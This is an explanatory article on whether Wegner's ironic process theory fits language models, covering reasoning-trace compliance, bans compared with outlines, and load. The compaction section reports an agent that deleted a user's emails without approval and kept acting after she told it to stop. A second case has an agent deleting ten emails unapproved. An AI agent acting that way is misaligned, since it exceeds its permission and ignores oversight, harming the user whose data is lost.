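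An average over such different instructions can also hide what a model does well. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that, across twelve models, skill at leaving things out of a trace was not associated with skill at adding to it or changing its style. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar problem with answers, where turning on a model's thinking mode can make it worse at following particular instructions without changing its average score much.

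The models may not have known which part of their output the instruction covered. To check, Kwon and colleagues gave three models a prompt that identified the trace by the markers around it, but compliance hardly changed.

### Harder questions and second attempts

Models complied less often on harder sets of questions. Kwon and colleagues correlated each model's compliance with accuracy across the five sources of questions, and the correlations averaged 0.78. But each correlation rests on only five points, and harder questions also lead to longer traces. Adjusting for trace length reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1, but barely changed it for GPT-OSS-20B.

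Difficulty probably affects compliance in answers too. Qwen3-235B's compliance was 69.8 points higher in its answers than in its traces on school arithmetic, but only 26.2 points higher on a mathematics competition. Compliance in its traces didn't rise much on average, so the gap probably narrowed because its answers complied less often on the competition problems.

This looks a little like the effect of cognitive load in people. But ironic process theory predicts specifically that load will bring out the thing a person is trying to avoid. A model that stops using capitals on a hard problem has just gone back to its usual way of writing.

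Kwon and colleagues also tried telling a model that its reasoning trace had broken the instruction and letting it try again. Compliance rose by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but no model reached 45%. The rise was partly because only the failures got another attempt. It was largest for word limits, where the later traces were often shorter anyway because the model was reviewing earlier work.

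### Training models to follow instructions in the trace

Kwon and colleagues suggest that models follow these instructions poorly because developers train them heavily to reach correct answers and pay little attention to how the reasoning traces are written. If so, training on traces that follow instructions should help. They rewrote some of GPT-OSS-20B's own traces to comply with the instructions and fine-tuned the model on 238 examples. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

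Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, got larger gains from a wider range of instructions. Their training examples included requests for traces written as a dialogue or in the voice of Albert Einstein or Jack Sparrow. They tested the models on kinds of instruction that the training hadn't included. The table shows the share of instructions that four Qwen3 models followed on one general test, before training and after the training that worked best for traces.

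| Model | Traces before | Traces after | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.9% | 56.2% | 70.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 65.3% | 84.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.3% | 76.3% | 87.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.2% | 68.4% | 89.9% | 54.4% |

Before training, larger models were much better than smaller ones at following instructions in their answers, but hardly any better in their reasoning traces. The trace scores may even overstate how well the models follow instructions, because a long trace can satisfy some instructions, such as including a certain keyword, by accident.

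Training on traces made the answers much worse. Puerto and colleagues therefore trained two small sets of extra weights, one for the trace and one for the answer, and switched between them when the trace ended. With this method, Qwen3-14B followed 68.4% of instructions in its traces and 87.0% in its answers. The two skills seem compatible, but a model that learns one doesn't automatically learn the other.

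The same models were also tested on a ban with practical consequences. Their prompt contained a secret and a password, and they could reveal the secret only to a user who gave the password. The instructions forbade them to write the password anywhere or to write the secret in the trace. This ban is awkward to follow because a natural way to check a password is to write it out and compare it with the user's. The training raised Qwen3-14B's privacy score by 51.9 points, although none of its examples were about privacy. As in Castricato and colleagues' experiment, training made bans work much better even on material it hadn't covered.

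The training often made the models less useful at their main task. The models are also fairly small and date from 2025, and outsiders can't easily run the same test on the strongest models when companies hide their reasoning traces.

### When reasoning interferes with instructions about the answer

Writing a trace can also make a model worse at following instructions about its answer. Fu, Gu and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026. They gave 23 open models 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three instructions about the response, such as to use exactly three bullet points or to answer in Chinese. They scored compliance in two ways:

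hard accuracy = 1 if the response follows every instruction, otherwise 0

soft accuracy = (instructions followed) / (instructions given)

The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on 50.7% of the problems. Training models to reason seems to be part of why they don't follow instructions more often. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on another model's reasoning traces, and its average score on mathematics tests rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, but the share of problems on which it followed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 7.9%.

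Researchers suspected that long traces reduce compliance by putting more text between the instruction and the answer. Responses with longer traces complied less often, but this could be because the problems were harder. As a better test, they lengthened traces artificially by adding the word "Wait" whenever a small model was about to stop reasoning. Soft accuracy fell steadily as they did this more often.

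Repeating the instruction at the end of the trace partly restored compliance. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The other two models also complied more and solved fewer problems. But the repeated instruction came after another "Wait", which by itself may have led the models to abandon correct solutions. Adding "Wait" without the instruction would test this.

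Instructions reduced accuracy even when they were not repeated. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without instructions and 64.3% with them, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 52.9% to 31.7%. Two of the 23 models did slightly better with instructions. For the four models that Fu and colleagues examined, accuracy fell more on the easiest set of problems than on the hardest. If following instructions used up some limited capacity for reasoning, accuracy should fall most on hard problems, so some of the loss may have another cause, such as an unusual format that makes a correct answer harder for the scoring software to find.

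### What it costs to choose the language

Researchers can see more clearly what a model loses by complying when the instruction is about language, because they can compare traces in different languages on the same problem. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open models on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. When they told a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 which language to use on competition problems, it complied in 46% of its traces. When asked to think in French, it nearly always wrote in English, even if the question was in French, and when asked to think in Japanese, it mostly wrote in Chinese.

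They then began the model's trace with a sentence in the chosen language saying that it would think in that language. Compliance rose to 98%, and accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On easier school problems, the model's accuracy did not fall.

Qi and colleagues also report that the full DeepSeek-R1 tended to think in English when they asked for French. Kwon and colleagues found that the model always used whichever of seven languages they named, including French. The two studies worded their instructions differently and may have used different versions of the model. Either difference could explain why the results conflict, but the conflict makes any single compliance rate for language unreliable.

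The reasoning language itself seems to account for much of the lost accuracy. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) kept the questions in English and changed only the language of the reasoning trace. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on medium-difficulty problems.

| Language of the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 53.6% |
| Languages with a lot of training text | 45.9% |
| Languages with a moderate amount | 44.8% |
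| Languages with little | 13.2% |

The loss is far larger for languages that appear least in the model's training data. If the effort of obeying an instruction were the main problem, the loss should be similar for every language. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) similarly concludes that the limit is a model's ability to sustain reasoning in the language, not its ability to follow the instruction.

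In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), forcing a model to reason in a widely used language usually changed accuracy by only one or two points. However, the method that came closest to perfect compliance was the least accurate of those tested. Training can help, but it can take several steps. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to reason in Japanese after further training on Japanese text and then rewards for using the language. The paper still questions whether this was worthwhile.

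### Shorter and terser reasoning

Asking for less reasoning can improve accuracy when a model would otherwise write too much. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested large models on problems where they had done worse than small ones. The large models got 66.5% right when told to be brief and 61.7% when told to give only the answer. The paper concludes that some reasoning helped, but that the models normally wrote too much. The result is weaker evidence about other problems, because the large models' usual approach was already failing on these.

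Training a model to be brief has a clearer drawback. Fu and colleagues trained a small model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, its hard accuracy on instructions was 19.1% and its average mathematics score was 28.7%. With about 8,000, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8%. The shorter limit helped the model follow instructions but left it too few tokens for hard mathematics.

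A model may reason tersely without being told to. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote the notes from a DeepSeek model's earlier reasoning and then let the model continue. Compared with the version the researchers called clean, the model reasoned 24.5% less after notes in relaxed prose and 37.4% less after extremely telegraphic notes. Every continuation succeeded, so the tasks may have been too easy to show whether shorter reasoning hurts performance. There were only ten sets of notes, and shortening them also changed their wording and grammar. But the result fits with what Qi and colleagues found when they wrote the opening of the trace themselves. A model tends to continue in the style of the text it already has, and an example of that style may influence it more than an instruction to use it.

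The best style also depends on the task. *StyleBench* (2025) found that elaborate reasoning styles often used more tokens for smaller gains on questions that mainly required knowledge. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) raised the accuracy of smaller Qwen3 models on graduate-level science questions by 3.3% to 5.7% by making their reasoning style more like that of the largest Qwen3 model. The largest model more often checked whether its method suited the problem, while the smaller ones tended to go over the same information repeatedly. "Style" here includes ways of solving a problem, which probably matter more than tone or punctuation.

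### A ban compared with a plan

Peng and colleagues came closest to comparing a ban with a replacement. They had a model write the reasoning for an answer it could already see, and either told it not to reveal the answer or gave it an outline of abstract steps to work from.

Besides the dependence of each step on the answer, they measured how many of the answer's words appeared in the working. They left out words already in the question and gave rare words more weight. They also measured how far reading the working would help someone predict the answer:

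predictability = [ℓ(answer | question, working) − ℓ(answer | question)] / −ℓ(answer | question)

Here ℓ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. If those tokens have an average surprisal of 2 bits given only the question and 1.9 bits given both the question and the working, the working removes 5% of the uncertainty. Negative results count as zero.

Peng and colleagues converted all three measures to a scale where 0 is the level found in reasoning written without seeing the answer, and 50 is roughly the middle of the four methods they compared. Lower scores are better. The last column shows results from repeating the experiment on a larger model.

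| Prompt | Shared words | Dependence at each step | Predictability of the answer | Dependence at each step, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 49.6 |
| Ban | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Ban with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 50.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 43.4 |

The outline clearly did best on every measure. The ban failed less dramatically. It slightly reduced the number of shared words and the predictability of the answer, and raised dependence at each step by about five points on one model and one point on the other.

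Training other models on the working gave similar results. Qwen3-8B scored higher on three of four main tests after training on working written under the ban with threats than after training on neutral working, but on long conversations the score fell from 38.2 to 33.0. Training on working written from an outline led to higher scores than either of the others on all four tests. None of this training helped with hard mathematics. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on a competition before the training, 33.3% after training on neutral working, and 44.2% after training with the best version of the outline method.

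### Is an ironic process needed to explain it?

The increase under the ban, which Peng and colleagues attribute to an ironic process, is not very reliable. Two other versions of the ban produced slightly less dependence than the neutral prompt, although they made the answer easier to predict from the working. An earlier measure of the writing process also appeared to show an increase, but with better calibration the ordinary ban scored about the same as the neutral prompt (10.65 and 10.88). Two AI judges also rated how far the answer seemed to drive the working. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the ban slightly worse than the neutral prompt, and GPT-5.4 rated it slightly better.

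The prompts also differ in that only the neutral one asks for "logical connections" between steps. A model not asked to connect its steps may write text that is harder to predict without knowing the answer, which would raise the measured dependence even if no monitoring occurred.

The outline may also have worked simply because it made the model plan before writing, as people are advised to do with essays, which is an explanation that doesn't require a theory of suppression. In one version of the method, the model wrote each part of the outline alongside the working instead of finishing the outline first. A Qwen3-8B model trained on the result scored 52.2 on a test of open-ended questions, compared with 59.5 for the full method and 50.8 for neutral working. Most of the benefit therefore depended on finishing the outline first.

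The outline is not a pure replacement instruction either, because its prompt includes a mild ban. It tells the model to name the operation in each step rather than reuse the wording of the answer. The red Volkswagen experiment similarly gave people both a distraction and a ban. The outline prompt is also far longer than the others and has detailed rules about the number of steps and the length of paragraphs.

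Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the mechanism. They predict that a ban will make the model attend more to the answer as it writes and make the answer easier for a probe to detect. A more direct test would be to swap the answer for a different one and measure how much the working changes. They did this for the neutral prompt and the outline, and the working was a little less sensitive to the swap with the outline. Repeating the test with the ban would show whether the ban makes the answer influence the working more.

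### Positive wording in practice

Prompting guides often recommend saying what the model should do. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) advises giving the model a target first and keeping prohibitions for firm limits, such as not inventing citations or deleting files without confirmation. It suggests replacing "Do not make the answer verbose" with a request for three bullet points of under twenty words each, with "No preamble. No summary."

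The suggested version is probably better, but it contains two bans of its own. Its main advantage is that it is specific. "Verbose" is vague, but a model, or the person checking its work, can count bullet points and words. A ban such as "Do not write more than three bullet points" is just as easy to check. Examples like this can't show that positive wording helps unless both versions are equally precise.

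Many developers use bans anyway, as OpenAI did with its instruction about goblins in Codex. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that about 31% of the software prompts it examined contained at least one negative instruction, although these made up only 7% of all instructions. Rana notes that researchers have studied negative instructions much less systematically than positive ones.

Researchers could use the instructions in *ReasonIF* as a starting point for a fair comparison, giving the same models the same questions with three different prompts. One prompt would include "do not use commas", another would include "separate your clauses with full stops", and a third would mention commas without forbidding them. If the positive version produced fewer commas than the ban, that would support the advice. If the ban produced more commas than the neutral mention, that would be the first sign in a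 reasoning trace of the effect Wegner described.

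## Where does the comparison between people and models break down?

The comparison is weakest for the most specific part of ironic process theory, its explanation of why suppression backfires. Wegner proposed two mental processes, one of which keeps going when attention runs short, and nobody has shown that a language model has anything like them. Models also differ from people in how they retain an instruction, what makes a task harder for them and what they carry over afterwards. Of the seven predictions, these differences affect the one about load most, because it is hard to say what would count as a test of it.

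### Remembering the ban

Volunteers in a white bear experiment have to remember the instruction not to think of a white bear, and recalling it brings the bear to mind. A model's instructions stay in its input, so it doesn't have to recall them.

The prediction that a forbidden topic will appear more than a neutrally mentioned one is weaker for models than for people. People told not to think about bears have to keep the ban in mind, which reminds them of bears, but they don't have to keep recalling a passing remark about bears. In a model, a ban and a neutral mention both stay in the input, so they supply the same reminders.

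Long tasks are an exception. Agents, systems that let a model work through many steps by itself, can produce more text than the model can take in. The software then replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction, and the summary may leave out the ban. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had models rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't go online and don't base the new code on the old. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of the other lost information by rereading its own files, but a rule the user typed may have existed only in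 the conversation.

In February 2026, the AI researcher Summer Yue asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The agent began clearing out her old emails anyway, and carried on after she typed "Stop don't do anything". The programmer Simon Willison quotes her on his blog as saying that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. Compaction may explain why the agent started, but not why it continued after a new order. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a similar case in which the compaction summary changed the job into deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten without approval.

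When a model mentions a banned topic because a summary dropped the ban, the failure resembles forgetting more than failed suppression, since the model no longer has an instruction to avoid the topic. If the summary still names the topic, it does so as a neutral mention. Anyone who tests bans over long tasks should save the summaries and check that they still include the ban.

### The missing monitor

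Wegner's theory depends on the search for distractions taking a lot of attention and the check for the bear taking little. If both processes lacked attention under mental load, people would get worse at suppression, but the bear would not become especially likely to come to mind.

Peng and colleagues didn't directly observe their model checking for the forbidden answer, but inferred that it was from the way its working depended on that answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati more cautiously offer monitoring as one possible interpretation of their probe scores. They say their experiments can't determine whether representing the forbidden concept helps a model comply or just accompanies compliance.

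The experiment in which removing the direction for "France" made a model output "France" is better evidence that something inside a model helps it avoid an answer. It still doesn't show a separate process that keeps working when others fail. A standard language model passes every token through the same stack of layers, so there is no obvious reason why a second task should disrupt searching but not checking. A reasoning model might also check itself in its trace, with a line such as "I haven't mentioned the tower so far", but that line uses tokens, just as looking for another sight to visit does. If a length limit forced the model to drop something, it could easily drop the check first, which is the reverse of what Wegner proposed.

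If a model has no monitor that runs with little effort, the theory gives no reason to expect a forbidden topic to surface when the model has a second task. It also gives less reason to expect that avoiding the topic will reduce accuracy, although a ban might do that in other ways. Even if researchers found parts of a model that raise the forbidden word's probability only under a ban, they would still have to show that a second task disables the parts that lower the probability but not the parts that raise it.

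### What counts as load?

Researchers often load people's minds by having them remember digits, but this task is easy for a model. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, found that all nine models they tested could repeat lists of 20 digits perfectly, while people averaged 6.88 digits. Giving a model the nine-digit number that turned people's moods in the wrong direction would therefore add almost no load.

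Studies of models have mostly added distracting text instead. Mann and colleagues treated the forbidden word's probability after their longest distractors as its natural probability, assuming that the ban would have worn off by then. In Wegner's theory, the ironic effect should be strongest under heavy load, so the longest distractors are an odd baseline for measuring it.

Adding text also doesn't have a single, uniform effect. *CogniLoad* (2025) varied the length of reasoning problems, their difficulty and the share of statements that were relevant. Length reduced accuracy the most. The share of relevant statements had a less regular effect. Accuracy was typically lowest when 25% to 50% of statements were relevant, and it recovered as that share rose further.

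Someone who hears that "some students passed" usually concludes that not all of them did. Some experiments have found that people draw this conclusion less often while holding something in memory. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (October 2026), Kou, Yang and colleagues predicted that a memory load would have the same effect on models with their reasoning switched off. They measured how often models drew such conclusions from "some", "or" and similar words. With 2,048 words of unrelated text before the question, the rate fell from 22.6% to 14.2% in Qwen3-8B but rose from 14.5% to 20.9% in Qwen3-14B. They recorded the prediction as not supported.

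The study calls the added text a memory load, but the prompt told the models to ignore it, so they had nothing to remember. A volunteer given a few pages of irrelevant reading and told they could forget it would have a much easier time than one rehearsing digits. The results therefore don't show that load has no consistent effect on models.

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, separated the effect of extra text from the effect of extra work. They alternated the words of a sentence with the parts of a sum, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". In one condition the model ignored the sums, and in another it solved them before answering a question about the sentence. Some of the sentences were absurd, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", which people under cognitive load tend to misread as the sensible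 version.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made more of these misreadings when they had to solve the sums. The other four models did worse when the text merely contained sums, and having to solve them generally made no significant difference. If Emura and Sugawara had compared only sentences without sums and sentences with sums to solve, they would have concluded that all seven models respond to load as people do. A study of forbidden topics could use the same design, testing both a ban on a topic and a neutral mention of it with sums to ignore and with sums to solve. The match would still be imperfect, because writing out the solutions puts more text between the ban and the answer.

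Researchers could also limit the model's memory. In the digit study, Wang and colleagues got more human-like scores by letting models keep only four notes and answer from those alone. A ban would then compete with the rest of the task for space in the notes. But if the ban were dropped from the notes, the model would simply have forgotten it, like an agent after compaction.

### What can last from one request to the next?

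Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, describe the standard chat model with a short formula:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here yₜ is the model's reply, xₜ is the latest message, Hₜ₋₁ is the visible conversation before it, and π is the set of probabilities from which the software picks the reply. These probabilities are conditioned only on xₜ and Hₜ₋₁, which don't include reasoning traces from earlier turns because standard chat interfaces discard them.

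This is why such a model can't properly host a game of Hangman. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e" and the player guesses C. The host should say yes if the word is "cake" and no if it is "game". The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probabilities of answering yes or no are also the same, whatever word it may have chosen in its discarded trace. Baldelli and colleagues prove that no system of this kind can both keep the chosen word secret and answer consistently with it.

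A person can stay preoccupied with a forbidden topic without mentioning it. In a chat model, any such preoccupation has to come from the visible text, and the model computes it again for each reply. A new conversation contains none of that text, unless the product saves notes from old conversations and inserts them into new ones. So the prediction that a topic rebounds can apply only within one context. Even there, the comparison with people is loose, because the ban is still in the input after the user lifts it, and the message that lifts it may name the topic again. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "attentional residue" for interference from earlier topics in a conversation. This may be the closest thing models have to a rebound, but a topic wouldn't have to be forbidden to cause it.

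The same fact allows an experiment that would be impossible with people, because nobody can erase an instruction a volunteer has already received. After the model has written its first plan for Paris, the researcher can delete the ban from the transcript, keep the plan, and ask for a second one. If the tower appears in the second plan just as often as it does with the ban left in, the ban's wording isn't what brings it back. The model might include the tower simply because the first plan left out an obvious sight.

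### Means and motives

Software can make it impossible for a model to write a particular word, as the Taboo experiments showed, but nothing can do this to a person's thoughts. If a commercial chatbot's answer leaves out a banned word, that therefore doesn't prove the model followed the ban, because the company may also block or filter words. This could distort any comparison of compliance rates, including the one between bans and replacement instructions. Researchers can avoid the problem by running open models themselves.

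People may also resent being told what to think. Mann and colleagues cite this reaction, called reactance, as one of the standard explanations of the effect in people, but their experiment doesn't test for it in models. A model can write like someone who resents an order, because its training data includes writing by many people who do, but that doesn't show that it has a motive that persists after the order ends. If reactance causes part of the rebound in people, we should expect a smaller rebound in models. Some advice from human research may not transfer either. Permission to think a forbidden thought can relieve a person, but it may just make the instruction less clear to a model.

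Practice is even harder to match between people and models. It changes a person slightly, but repeating a task within one conversation doesn't change a model's weights. Training can change them drastically, so comparing a model before and after training is more like comparing two people than watching one person improve. Kou and colleagues followed OLMo-3, an open model, through its training. When it answered without reasoning, it took "some" to mean "not all" in 75.6% of cases before it was trained on examples of reasoning, and in 39.7% afterwards.

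Repetition within a conversation may even make bans less effective. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 3 complied with bans 73% of the time at the fifth turn, 33% at the sixteenth and 20% at the twenty-fifth. Its compliance with instructions to include something stayed at 100%. A required status line appears in every earlier reply, which gives the model examples to copy, but a successful omission leaves no visible example in the conversation.

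That might matter more than whether an instruction says "do" or "don't". Two other models were unreliable at following one of the positive instructions, which also left no visible sign in their replies. The result appears to contradict the prediction that practice improves avoidance, but it isn't a clean test because the later turns also came after much more text.

### Models have read about white bears

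Wegner's experiment is famous, and the training data for any large model will include many accounts of it. A model told not to think of a white bear might therefore mention one because people in those accounts do. Psychologists face this problem only with volunteers who have already learned about the experiment. Even if the model isn't imitating those people, its training to predict text could make it more likely to mention white bears, because in ordinary text the words "don't think of a white bear" often introduce a discussion of them.

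Models don't automatically reproduce human limitations, even when asked to. When Wang and colleagues told their models to behave like human participants in a memory experiment, the models still recalled all 20 digits. Reminding them that people have limited memories helped only a few. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) mention in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that models asked to predict people's choices between gambles greatly overestimate how rational people are. But the white bear story is easier to imitate than a limit of about seven digits, because everyone who tells the story includes the result.

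One control would be to repeat the experiment with a topic that has no such story attached, such as grey otters, matched to white bears for how often the model brings them up unprompted. Suppose that a ban on white bears produces 15 more mentions per 100 traces than a neutral mention does, and a ban on grey otters produces 2 more. (These figures are invented.) Then:

extra effect for white bears = (ban − neutral, white bears) − (ban − neutral, grey otters) = 15 − 2 = 13

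Most of the apparent ironic effect would then be specific to white bears, most likely because the model was imitating the white bear story. The instruction should say "leave out" rather than "don't think of", which could evoke the story whatever animal is named.

A model might still apply the lesson of the story to otters. To test for that, the researcher could write one prompt saying that people find such instructions surprisingly easy to follow and another saying that people find them surprisingly hard. If the model mentions otters more often with the second prompt, its output is probably conforming to the expectation set by the prompt. No published study of forbidden topics seems to have used these controls.

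### The case for borrowing from psychology

Ku and colleagues argue that researchers trying to understand language models are in much the same position as psychologists, who have long studied a system whose workings they couldn't observe directly. They propose borrowing psychology's methods and organise them by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns the problem a system has to solve, the algorithmic level the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level the physical parts that carry them out.

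A person and a model told not to think about white bears have similar problems to solve, since each has to keep going while leaving something out. Wegner proposed that people do this with two processes. Models could use a different algorithm, in which case some of the findings about people would apply to them and others would not.

We can also find rival explanations by looking at the problem a system was built to solve. A model learns to predict text, so Ku and colleagues expect it to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. By the same reasoning, a model should have the most trouble avoiding the words it was most likely to write, which is what Rana found.

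Research on people has a good record of identifying tasks worth testing on models, even when the mechanism turns out to be different. The six tasks that Liu and colleagues took from psychology revealed losses in performance from written reasoning that ordinary tests had tended to miss. Kou and colleagues started with two theories of how people understand "some", which were useful for studying models even if neither is right about people. In the first theory, concluding "not all" takes effort, so more reasoning should produce this conclusion more often. In the second, people reach the conclusion by default and may cancel it on reflection. Reasoning made 30 of 40 open models more literal about "some" or "or", which fits the second theory better.

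One objection is that any system has to represent a banned concept to obey the ban, so finding the bear inside a model is no more surprising than finding swear words in a swear filter. Ramnauth and Scassellati accept the premise, writing that "to suppress a concept, the model must first represent it." The resemblance to people would be trivial if it went no further.

Ironic process theory predicts not only that a system will represent what it is told to suppress, but also that suppression will backfire under load and that the suppressed thought will rebound when suppression ends. A swear filter represents the words it blocks without showing either effect. A high probe score under a ban therefore can't count in favour of the theory, and only evidence of backfire under load or rebound can. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that harder or longer tasks might produce stronger effects than they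 found, which is reasonable if the tasks impose something closer to human load than extra reading.

Models have an advantage over people as subjects because a researcher can run the same model under every condition with no memory of the others, which removes the problem of task order that complicates many of the human results. Kou and colleagues did this with reasoning switched off, limited and unlimited, and cut traces short to see what answer the model would give at each point. With an empty trace, Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" 35.8% of the time. After 128 tokens of its own reasoning the figure was 52.0%, and by the end it was 1.1%. Researchers could use the same method to test whether a forbidden topic becomes more or less prominent as a trace goes on. But a thousand runs of one model are still observations of a single subject, and two models from the same family moved in opposite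 directions when Kou and colleagues gave them the same kind of text to ignore.
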